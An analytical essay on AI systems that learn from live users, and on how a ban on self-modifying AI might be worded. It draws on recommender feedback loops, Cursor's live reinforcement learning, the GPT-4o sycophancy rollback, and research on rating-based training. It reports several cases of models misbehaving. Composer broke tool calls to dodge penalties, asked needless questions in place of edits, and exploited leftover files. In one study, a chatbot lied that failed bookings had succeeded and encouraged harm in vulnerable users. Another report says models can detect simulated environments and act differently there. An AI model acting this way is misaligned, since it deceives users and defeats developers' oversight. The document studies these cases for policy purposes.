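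The researchers wanted to know when a learner would take the second route. In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current and previous choices. Defecting always earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would mean it had found a way to benefit from changing its own future circumstances.

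Plain policy-gradient learners defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate put themselves in better circumstances, so they scored higher and were copied. With large populations, cooperation often took over, even though each agent's own update rule still ignored the future. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs without an outer loop.

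Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article on a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and where readers who disliked the articles they were shown came back less often. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader remained. At accuracies below 60%, however, the outer loop caused less drift than ordinary training. As a remedy, the researchers proposed moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but failed on the simulated news site.

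This is a toy model, and its designers built the influence on readers into it, so it can't show how much real feeds change people. It does establish that the method of selecting models matters independently of the update rule. Many companies already have an outer loop of roughly this kind, in which they run several versions of a recommender on live users and keep the one with the best engagement figures. Even if no version has learned to shape its audience, the company may select one that happens to do so.

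### The argument from precedent

The long record of online learning is a convincing argument against treating weight changes as dangerous in themselves. Enormous numbers of people have used models that changed daily or, like some video feeds, every few minutes, and there is no sign that these updates ever led to an owner losing control of an ad ranker or spam filter. A literal ban on weight changes would halt all of these products.

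The precedent is much weaker support for letting just any model learn while deployed. A click predictor outputs a number between 0 and 1, and no amount of training will make it write code or send an email. That limit explains much of its good record, so we can't infer from the record what would happen if a model that can already write code and send email learned from its users every few minutes.

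The record also includes real damage. Planted messages could make a learning filter useless, and feedback can keep good items from being shown. Krueger and colleagues cite earlier work that links recommenders' feedback effects to filter bubbles and radicalisation, though it is hard to separate a feed's influence from what its users would have chosen anyway. A ban on self-improvement would be a poor remedy for these harms, none of which involves an AI system escaping control. A recommender with frozen weights would still influence what people see and come to like, and freezing them would mainly stop it from learning which kinds of influence best serve its objective.

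### Recommenders built from language models

An exemption for narrow systems, a seemingly natural compromise, is harder to write than it was ten years ago because several companies have begun to build recommenders out of general-purpose language models. *PLUM* (He, Heldt et al., 2025) describes one that YouTube uses to find candidate videos. The team started with a small Google Gemini model and added codes that stand for videos to its vocabulary. They continued its pretraining on watch histories and video descriptions, then trained it to predict the code of the next video a user would click. It keeps learning from about 250 million new examples a day. In live tests, adding its suggestions increased the number of engaged users by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for short ones.

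The model could still write free text after the middle stage, before it specialised in retrieval, so it is a general language model that was later narrowed to recommendation. An exemption for models that "can only" recommend would therefore require someone to check what general ability remains. This is feasible, since He and colleagues tracked the loss of language skills with standard text benchmarks. PLUM complicates the wording of an exemption more than it weakens the case for one, because the model is small, with 900 million weights active at a time, and daily training to predict video clicks is unlikely to give it many other abilities.

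Other platforms have moved in the same direction. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that matched Kuaishou's entire multi-stage recommender on its main feed and took over all requests in its local-services business. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) adds a slower "thinking" process, which Kuaishou tried on 5% of local-services traffic for ten days. In January 2026, according to PPC Land, X announced that its feed ranked posts with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, ported from Grok-1. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considered the published code less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions had openly revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but a trained model now selects what appears. An inspector can therefore no longer tell how the feed will behave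 just by reading the code.

AI systems that redesign recommenders pose a harder problem for an exemption. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro much of the work of YouTube's machine-learning engineers. One agent proposes changes to the ranking model's code, trains the resulting models and scores them on past data. Another picks the most promising versions each day, tests them on live traffic and records how users respond. Both consult a journal of earlier experiments. The agents can change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into new weights), the model's architecture and the reward. Engineers need only supply the initial research idea and review the final figures, so users may encounter a new version before any person has looked at its results.

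In one case, an agent searched user logs and added a factor to the reward for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. The new reward raised the main measure for that part of YouTube by 0.17%. On average, the agents' changes did better on YouTube-wide performance than 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months. The agents ran about 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for people, and their language-model use cost about $20,000 over six months.

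The products here are all video feeds, which a narrow-system exemption would presumably cover. But a general-purpose AI is doing AI research on the feeds' ranking models and rewriting the definition of success they learn from, so ControlAI's condition that no AI should improve other AIs would plainly apply. This isn't recursive in the usual sense, because a better YouTube feed doesn't make Gemini a better engineer. Still, little about the method is specific to video, and the same agents adapted to a second YouTube feed with different data and a different model. Krueger and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because the agents form an outer loop that selects models by their effects on users. Wang and colleagues do set limits for the agents on certain measures, and their paper contains no evidence that the selected models manipulate anyone.

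Most such projects still involve people in important steps. According to *AgentX* (2026), recommender development is slow, with release cycles often measured in weeks, because it depends on engineers. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a process in which engineers choose which candidates to test live and a person reviews each candidate before any full release, although the long-term aim is to automate those stages too. *EvoRec* (2026), a research framework, already advertises "continuous model self-evolution without human intervention".

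An exemption could avoid much of this difficulty by covering a kind of update instead of a kind of product. Routine retraining under a recipe that people wrote would be exempt, whether the model ranked ads or filtered spam. A recipe that another AI had rewritten would need separate permission, even for a model that recommends videos.

### How the tests sort these systems

| System | Do weights change? | Do its own outputs supply the training signal? | Does its ability rise? |
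|---|---|---|---|
| Google's click predictor | Yes, as clicks arrive | Partly: its predictions affect which ads people see, but users decide whether to click | Slightly, at one task |
| SpamBayes | Yes, at each retraining | No: senders write the messages and users label them | Slightly, and it can fall sharply |
| OneRec-V2 | Yes, continually | Yes for the data, no for the scores | Slightly, on most measures of engagement |
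| YouTube's ranking model with Gemini agents | Yes, in each new version | Partly: it ranks what people see, and another AI can rewrite the reward | By about 0.9% over seven changes |

The weight-change test covers all four systems, so it gives a regulator no reason to examine YouTube's agents before SpamBayes. The training-signal test distinguishes between them better and identifies OneRec-V2, where the effect of a model's own data is measurable. It is less useful for the YouTube system, because the new influence on training comes from a different AI, and a ban based only on the model's own outputs would not cover that.

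A capability-gain test would allow nearly all of these updates. The seven changes that Wang and colleagues list for one YouTube feed add up to a gain of 0.91% on its main measure. Monolith's live result might exceed a 10% limit, but only because of the choice of baseline. Users' interests shift, so a model that stops learning gets worse at predicting today's clicks. An updated model therefore looks much better than a stale copy, although it may predict today's clicks no better than the old model predicted last week's. A regulator using this test would need to distinguish new ability from keeping up with users' interests, and would still have no reason to notice that an AI had rewritten the reward.

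## Cursor: reinforcement learning from live user behaviour

Cursor uses its users' behaviour to retrain language models that write and run code, and releases the results within hours. Such models usually keep the same weights until the next major release. Recommenders are updated as quickly as Cursor's models, but most can only rank things. Cursor's engineers have described their process, including some of its failures, in unusual detail.

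### Learning when to stay silent

In September 2025, Cursor released a version of its Tab model trained on live user responses. It made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* compares Cursor's approach with how GitHub Copilot, a rival product, handled unwanted suggestions in 2022. Copilot had a separate filter that used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. It hid any suggestion with less than a 15% predicted chance of acceptance. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold unwanted suggestions, by rewarding accepted suggestions (0.75) and penalising rejected ones (−0.25).

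The size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. The table below starts from 100 suggestions and an earlier accept rate of 30%, which ZenML considers a reasonable guess. It also rests on the assumption that the 28% is a relative increase.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 79 | −21% |
| Accepted | 30 | 30.3 | +1% |
| Not accepted | 70 | 48.7 | −30% |
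| Accept rate | 30% | 38.4% | +28% |
| Total reward | 5 | 10.6 | +112% |

On these assumptions, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw far fewer useless ones. ZenML points out that hiding the least promising suggestions would raise the accept rate even if the rest were no better. A capability-gain test could therefore measure the gain from the same update as either 1% or more than 100%, depending on the metric.

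### Why old records can mislead

The rewards in a policy gradient method move the weights in the right direction only if each action appears in the records about as often as the current model would choose it.

Suppose Tab can complete a line in two ways. Users accept completion A 50% of the time and completion B 40% of the time, so A averages 0.25 points per showing and B averages 0.15. An old version of the model showed A 200 times and B 800 times, so A earned 50 points in total and B earned 120. The current version chooses each half the time, so each point raises the probability of its completion by the same amount. Training it on the old records would make B more likely, even though A has the higher average. In 1,000 fresh records, each completion would appear about 500 times, and A would earn about 125 points to B's 75.

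Engineers can correct old records by counting some actions more heavily than others. In this example, each showing of A would count 2.5 times and each showing of B 0.625 times, which brings the totals back to 125 and 75. This works badly for long outputs because the corrections for successive words multiply. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each of 1,000 words than the old one was, the whole text counts about 21,000 times, and a few such texts can outweigh all the others.

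Cursor mostly avoids the problem by collecting fresh data. ZenML reports that the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and gather enough responses for the next training step, which allows at most 12 to 16 steps a day. A rule that required a month of assessment before each release would limit Cursor to 12 steps a year.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a loop similar to Tab's for Composer, a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code across a whole project. Jackson and colleagues report that each cycle takes about five hours. It begins with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint, and the update adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint, including on CursorBench, a benchmark it built from its own engineers' coding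 sessions, and releases it if no result has fallen significantly.

Most of Composer's training doesn't use live user behaviour. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two main stages, continued pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that imitate the real editor. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks AI explained that one advantage of simulation is that the model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, which the training program can compare. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was easy and the model learns little from one more success. If only one succeeds, that attempt probably did something worth repeating. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so it is hard to tell whether a success came from a skilful answer or an easy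 task. Jackson and colleagues call the live signal noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

Live training has other drawbacks. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that chips sit idle for long periods while the company waits for on-policy data. Bad attempts in the live product also annoy customers, whereas in simulation they just waste some computing time. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano said that Cursor couldn't create a model from scratch this way, because a model must be fairly good before anyone will use it enough to provide feedback.

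Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report the starting rates or how many releases separated the two versions.

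### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned at least two forms of reward hacking during live training. One involved tool calls, the structured commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's software originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, presumably as junk data. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

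Training updates can produce this behaviour without any plan by the model, although Jackson and colleagues write that it "figured out" the trick and broke the calls deliberately. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt gets an average reward of −0.6, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so everything else becomes more likely, including a broken call that the model at first produced only by accident. On an easy task with an 80% chance of success, a genuine attempt gets an average reward of 0.6 and the broken calls disappear, so the model ends up breaking its tool calls mainly on hard tasks.

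The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls and giving them a negative reward. In the example, a broken call would now earn −1, so any attempt with some chance of success would do better. They don't explain how they noticed the problem. Tab's rewards deliberately create the same incentive to avoid risky attempts, since silence earns 0 and a bad suggestion earns less. The developers wanted the autocomplete model to stay quiet when it was unsure, but they didn't want an agent to avoid a penalty by making broken calls.

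Composer also learned to avoid penalties by responding to risky requests with a clarifying question instead of an edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask some questions, because a question is often the best response to an ambiguous request. But because of a quirk in the reward function, the incentive never reversed, even once only safe edits remained, and without intervention the model would have edited less and less.

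Jackson and colleagues don't describe the quirk. A reward that compared each edit with the average edit would have this effect, because some edits are always below average. Each time the model replaced the weakest edits with questions, the average would rise and other edits would fall below it. The engineers caught the decline by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

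### Users as a check on reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues consider reward hacking a greater risk in live training than in simulation, because a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores data. But they also argue that it is harder to sustain in live training. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users notice when their work isn't done, and their reactions can alert the company to the flaw being exploited.

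Cursor's own two cases give this argument limited support. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but their reactions had no effect on training as long as the software discarded those examples. Users could also see the unnecessary questions, but the reward didn't penalise these enough to prevent them. Engineers found that problem by watching the edit rate. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must by definition produce a better model. This is true, but reward hacking occurs precisely when the reward fails to capture that.

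Engineers can also catch cheating in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that during simulated training, engineers saw the model writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools. They say they added rewards against such habits when needed. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate cases. In some exercises, an agent deleted a feature from a program and the model had to rebuild it. In one exercise, Composer 2.5 used a leftover cache file to work out the deleted function's form. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Automated monitoring tools helped the engineers find both.

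Using real users prevents one sort of cheating. In an artificial exercise, a model cheats if it rebuilds a missing feature by using traces of it left in an old file, but a programmer who wanted the feature rebuilt would usually be glad the model found them. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes detect when they are in a simulated environment and behave differently there than in the live product. Training on real sessions removes that difference.

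However, users can only penalise problems they notice in time. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If an edit works today but causes a security flaw that someone discovers next month, the training program will probably count it as a success. User feedback is therefore a good defence against visible failures but a much weaker one against code that merely looks right. This weakness is likely to be worse in chat, where a user's approval may be the only evidence that an answer was good.

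### Later models and other companies

The live loop was still running after the launch of Composer 2. Cassano said in the podcast that Cursor found signs that users were "happy or sad" about the model's output, and that it shipped a new version every few hours. The company was trying to shorten the cycle to make training more stable, but expected to lengthen it again as agents took on longer tasks.

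SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, The Information reported in *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. The product became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026) in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, *Introducing Grok 4.6* and *Introducing Grok 4.7* describe reinforcement learning on difficult tasks but don't mention live updates, so it is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still in use.

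Deployment data still reach the models by a slower route. Grok 4.5's training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, showing how developers work with code and agents. Other parts of this training come closer to recursive self-improvement than the live loop. Groups of agents built and refined the practice environments for Grok 4.5, and Cursor estimates that some of these would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Grok 4.5 then regenerated worked examples for training Grok 4.6. A ban on rapid updates to models in service would not cover any of this work, because it took place between major releases.

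Few other accounts of live training on language models are as detailed as Cursor's. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a language-model system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The system receives daily reinforcement learning updates, with rewards based on clicks. In a ten-day test, these updates increased the click-through rate. The model writes its own suggestions, as Tab does, but its task is much closer to recommendation than to programming.

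RLinf, a team that develops software for reinforcement learning, built an open version of the Tab loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an editor plugin that reports an acceptance when the programmer presses Tab, and a rejection when the programmer does something else or waits more than ten seconds. The team didn't have enough users for a real trial, so the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 scored the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.532 to 6.897, slightly above the 6.545 that a model from the same family with about 20 times as many weights scored without this training. The small model may have learned what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly as well as how to write better code.

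GitHub also used an AI judge when it applied reinforcement learning to Copilot's edit suggestions, a product similar to Tab. A large reasoning model graded the suggestions, and people regularly revised the grading criteria. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI improving other AI would therefore probably cover GitHub's method, which trains on an AI's judgments before release, but might not cover Cursor's live loop, which experiments on customers.

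### Many small updates

Composer fails a weight-change test because every release adjusts its weights. In Composer 2's simulated training, the differences between successive versions of the trillion-weight model compressed to a few gigabytes, and Dzhulgakov noted that many weights don't change in a given step. A rule that exempted numerically small changes might therefore exempt updates that noticeably altered the model's behaviour. A rule that froze the weights would prevent the company from retraining a reward hack out of a model already in service. The company would have to withdraw the model or return to an older checkpoint.

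By a training-signal test, Composer is a mixed case like Tab, since the model supplies the text and users' reactions supply the scores. But when Cursor was discarding examples with invalid tool calls, Composer's own output determined which of its failures were used for training. This gave it some influence over the choice of training data, which Tab's developers and their software control. An inspector applying this test would need to look for such filters as well as ask who provides the rewards.

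Every live update would probably pass a capability-gain test. The gains in the A/B test are small, and lower latency isn't a new ability. The rise in edits kept doesn't necessarily mean better code either. For example, if one edit in five is risky, and users keep 90% of safe edits and 50% of risky ones, they keep 82% overall. If the model asks a question in place of every risky edit, users keep 90%, a relative gain of nearly 10%, even though the model hasn't learned to write better code.

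Cursor's slower training produced much larger changes than its five-hour updates did. On CursorBench, Composer 1 scored 38.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. A regulator worried about sudden jumps in ability should therefore focus more on major releases.

The updates could still add up. One release every five hours is about 1,750 a year. If releases improved a product measure by an average of just 0.1% each and the gains compounded, the measure would grow almost sixfold in a year. Many measures can't grow that much, such as the share of edits users keep, which can't exceed 100%, and progress usually slows as a model improves. Cursor hasn't published the cumulative effect of its live updates on Composer.

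Each release's effect would also be nearly impossible to measure. If Composer 1.5's 2.28% gain came from 50 releases, the average release contributed about 0.045%. Suppose users kept 80% of edits to begin with. To detect a gain that small by the usual statistical standards, Cursor would need about 19 million edits in each of two groups. A month of releases at the same rate would add up to a 6.7% gain, which Cursor could detect with about 800 edits in each group by comparing the latest version with the one from the start of the month.

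Small losses can go undetected in the same way. Cursor's tests look for significant regressions, but on a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance alone can move the score by two points. A decline of a tenth of a point per release would be too small to detect each time, but would add up to ten points after 100 releases, or about three weeks. Tests can also become less useful when related material enters the training data. An old copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in Grok 4.5's training data and gave that model an advantage on CursorBench. A limit on cumulative change would therefore require a fixed older checkpoint for comparison and some tasks that the company had kept out of training.

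## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and who changed the model

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. The incident is a useful case for asking whether a system that learns from its users is modified by the users who rate it, the developers who decide what the ratings are for, or the model whose answers attract those ratings.

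### Release and rollback

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the update's release, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the flattery without changing any weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

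OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, and gives each a weighting. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (The first account describes such ratings as part of its usual training, so the novelty may have been in how the company used them.)

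A small shift in weighting can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the users' ratings haven't changed.

The new model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user feedback, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

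Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one, known internally as HH, stood out because users were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI knew more about the update it chose than its own account suggests.

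The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic, so the reward added in April can't be the whole explanation. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had this fault, but restoring an earlier version would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

This was a single update run by developers, unlike Cursor's continuous loop. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and decided whether to release it. Users' ratings helped train the model, their behaviour in the A/B test helped select it, and their complaints helped get it withdrawn.

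A capability-gain test would have been little help here, because a more flattering model isn't necessarily more capable. The update might even have passed as a modest improvement, since users preferred it.

### Learning whom to flatter

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training before OpenAI's release. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and put it in simulated conversations about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. A second language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The training program treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, adjusted the weights, and repeated the process with the new model.

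Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave the lie good ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The profiles that the model read described those users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result also held when the profiles didn't mention gullibility, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

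The training favours such targeting because it raises the average score. Suppose sensible users score good advice 0.7 and harmful encouragement 0.2, while the vulnerable 2% score them 0.3 and 0.9. A model that always gives good advice averages 0.692, and one that always encourages harm averages 0.214. A model that tells the groups apart and gives each the response it scores higher averages 0.704. This is less than 2% better than always giving good advice, so a developer watching the average would see a slight improvement.

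Standard tests missed most of this. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often barely moved, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing in safety data did little to prevent the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

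These experiments show that rating-based training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does. Every user was simulated, and in most settings the rater was the Llama model that the researchers had started from. The booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers, which seems likely for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

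### When learning from users decays

A reward from users can also fail because they are polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied small language models that trained an adapter every night on selected attempts from that day's work, and varied who selected the attempts. In most of the experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online shop. The model began with a test score of about 13 out of 100.

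| Who selected the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's own score for each purchase | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, judging its own work | 27 |
| The model, after also hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

The model that judged its own work reached 55 by day 7, then lost most of the gain. In a separate year-long run, models that judged their work after hearing the user peaked at 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5, while a model that learned from the shop's score ended at 61. The failing models had mostly stopped completing purchases, probably because they accepted some failures as good work, which made similar failures more common the next day. But Kongsilp cautions that the self-judging models, unlike the model using the shop's score, also got second attempts at failed tasks, so the difference in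 judging may not explain the whole gap.

Kongsilp also tried having a separate, unchanging model make the decision from users' reactions. One version mistook messages such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval. Three of its five runs fell to scores of 0 to 3 after the first night, while the other two reached 55 and 57 by day 14. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, perhaps because clear verdicts supplied only about two lessons a day.

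Reading users' reactions more accurately doesn't help if users don't know what happened. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had done its job. Of the attempts accepted as lessons, 80% were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. A larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It still fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, so the customers' mistakes explain only part of the decline.

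Across 97 runs in the shop, models that learned from a larger share of failures did worse, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces almost nothing but failures. The first night is better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 0 to 3.

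In these experiments, learning from users lasted only when the judge kept failures out and the users could see the outcome. Flattery in chat doesn't meet the second condition, because someone told that their business plan is brilliant won't find out for months whether it is.

### Users, developers or the model

ChatGPT's users disagreed about whom to blame for its flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some considered it a side effect of the training method, others suspected a business decision to increase engagement, and a few blamed users themselves.

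The case that users changed a model looks strongest for Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay was supposed to develop its conversation by analysing and incorporating the language of tweets sent to it, according to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016). Microsoft shut it down in less than 24 hours because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. But The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users produced some of these messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw, so it is unclear how much users changed Tay and how much they just had it repeat what they wrote.

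Tay's attackers wanted the result they got, but people who gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up were judging one answer. They couldn't know how OpenAI would weigh their rating or how it would affect everyone else's chatbot. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) uses the term "symbiotic agency" for the way people and a chatbot like Tay act together. The term describes the causes well, but it doesn't identify anyone who could have stopped the update.

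Developers could have, and an experiment at Meta comes close to isolating their contribution. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the training weight given to predicted "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can add to an answer. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while love had 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with randomly assigned users, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third 28% more. The share of answers containing "bye" was 0.72% in the first version, 2.0% in the second and 2.8% in the third, which sometimes said goodbye on every turn.

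All three versions had the same starting model and similar users, so the differences came from how much the developers made hearts count in training. But no developer asked for the goodbyes. The model learned those from users' habits, because users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" in it was twice as likely to get one.

The argument that the model modified itself starts with the model having written every answer that users rated. Training can reinforce only what a model sometimes does, so two different models with the same users and reward could end up behaving differently. A model can also influence its raters. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, the model's advice affected whether users tried something harmful, which affected their later ratings.

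Williams and colleagues borrow a distinction between exploiting a flaw in the process that computes a reward and modifying that process, and they place their own results in the first category. A chatbot that gradually taught its users to like flattery would belong in the second, because its answers would change the standard used in its later training. This would be much closer to self-modification, but neither of OpenAI's accounts describes this happening.

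### What "self" could mean

These three arguments seem to compete mainly because "who changed the model?" can mean who caused the change, who chose it, or who is responsible for it.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame* (2025) defines the causal effect of a training stage as the difference between the model's actual behaviour and how it would have behaved without that stage's updates. The same test works for contributors. The April update would have turned out differently if the ratings, the developers' reward or the model's own answers had been missing, so all three helped to cause it. Choosing a change, unlike causing one, requires someone to compare possible changes and be able to reject them, and only OpenAI's staff did that for GPT-4o. Responsibility means having to explain the change and put right any harm.

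In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017) define learning software as software that "changes its program in response to its interactions". By that definition the software makes the change, yet they conclude that developers of such software, including Tay's, bear an additional burden of care.

A ban on AI that modifies "itself" could use any of the three meanings.

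| Meaning of "modifies itself" | GPT-4o update | Small model that selects its own nightly lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps to cause the change | Yes | Yes |
| The model chooses the change | No | Partly: it selects the lessons, but a fixed program does the training |
| The model is responsible for the change | No | No |

The causal meaning is too broad to be useful, because reinforcement learning always trains a model on its own outputs. A ban that used it would cover nearly every modern chatbot, including those whose developers check each version carefully. The third meaning is too narrow. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that responsibility can't belong directly to bots, because it depends on agency and rationality. If so, a ban on changes for which the AI is responsible would never apply.

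The public is less strict about this. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), about 40% of mock jurors' responses assigned some fault to an AI system that had leaked a manuscript. One juror gave it only 20% because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that people tended to hold developers causally responsible even when they saw the AI as the main actor. State attorneys general have also pursued OpenAI. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 of them demanded its records on sycophancy and other matters. Eight states are suing the company over ChatGPT's safety, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026).

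That leaves choice as the most workable meaning. It separates OpenAI's update from a system that decides what to learn, and it roughly matches the scoring half of the training-signal test. This boundary seems to reflect a real problem, since the nightly shopping models that chose what to learn became less competent over time, although nobody lost control of them.

### Is the developer always the modifier?

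There is a strong case that developers are always the ones who modify a learning system, even when nobody supervises the updates. They decide whether it learns at all, which user behaviour counts, how much it counts and when to stop. Users and models can affect the weights only through channels that developers opened. A restaurant that changes its menu according to customers' votes has still changed its own menu. On this view, a regulator has someone who can obey the rule, and a company cannot blame its product. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, credited Microsoft with taking ownership of its mistake over Tay, and contrasted this with a bot author who denied responsibility for his bots. OpenAI likewise accepted that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

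If this is right, current online updates are never self-modification, and a ban on it wouldn't affect them. The best reply is that approving a process is different from approving each of its results. The five shopping runs in which polite thanks were misread had the same designer, code and settings, but two ended near 56 and three near zero. Anyone who approved the process in advance had approved both outcomes without knowing which one a given user would get. If such a model trained every night on a million phones, the developer might never see most of the resulting weights.

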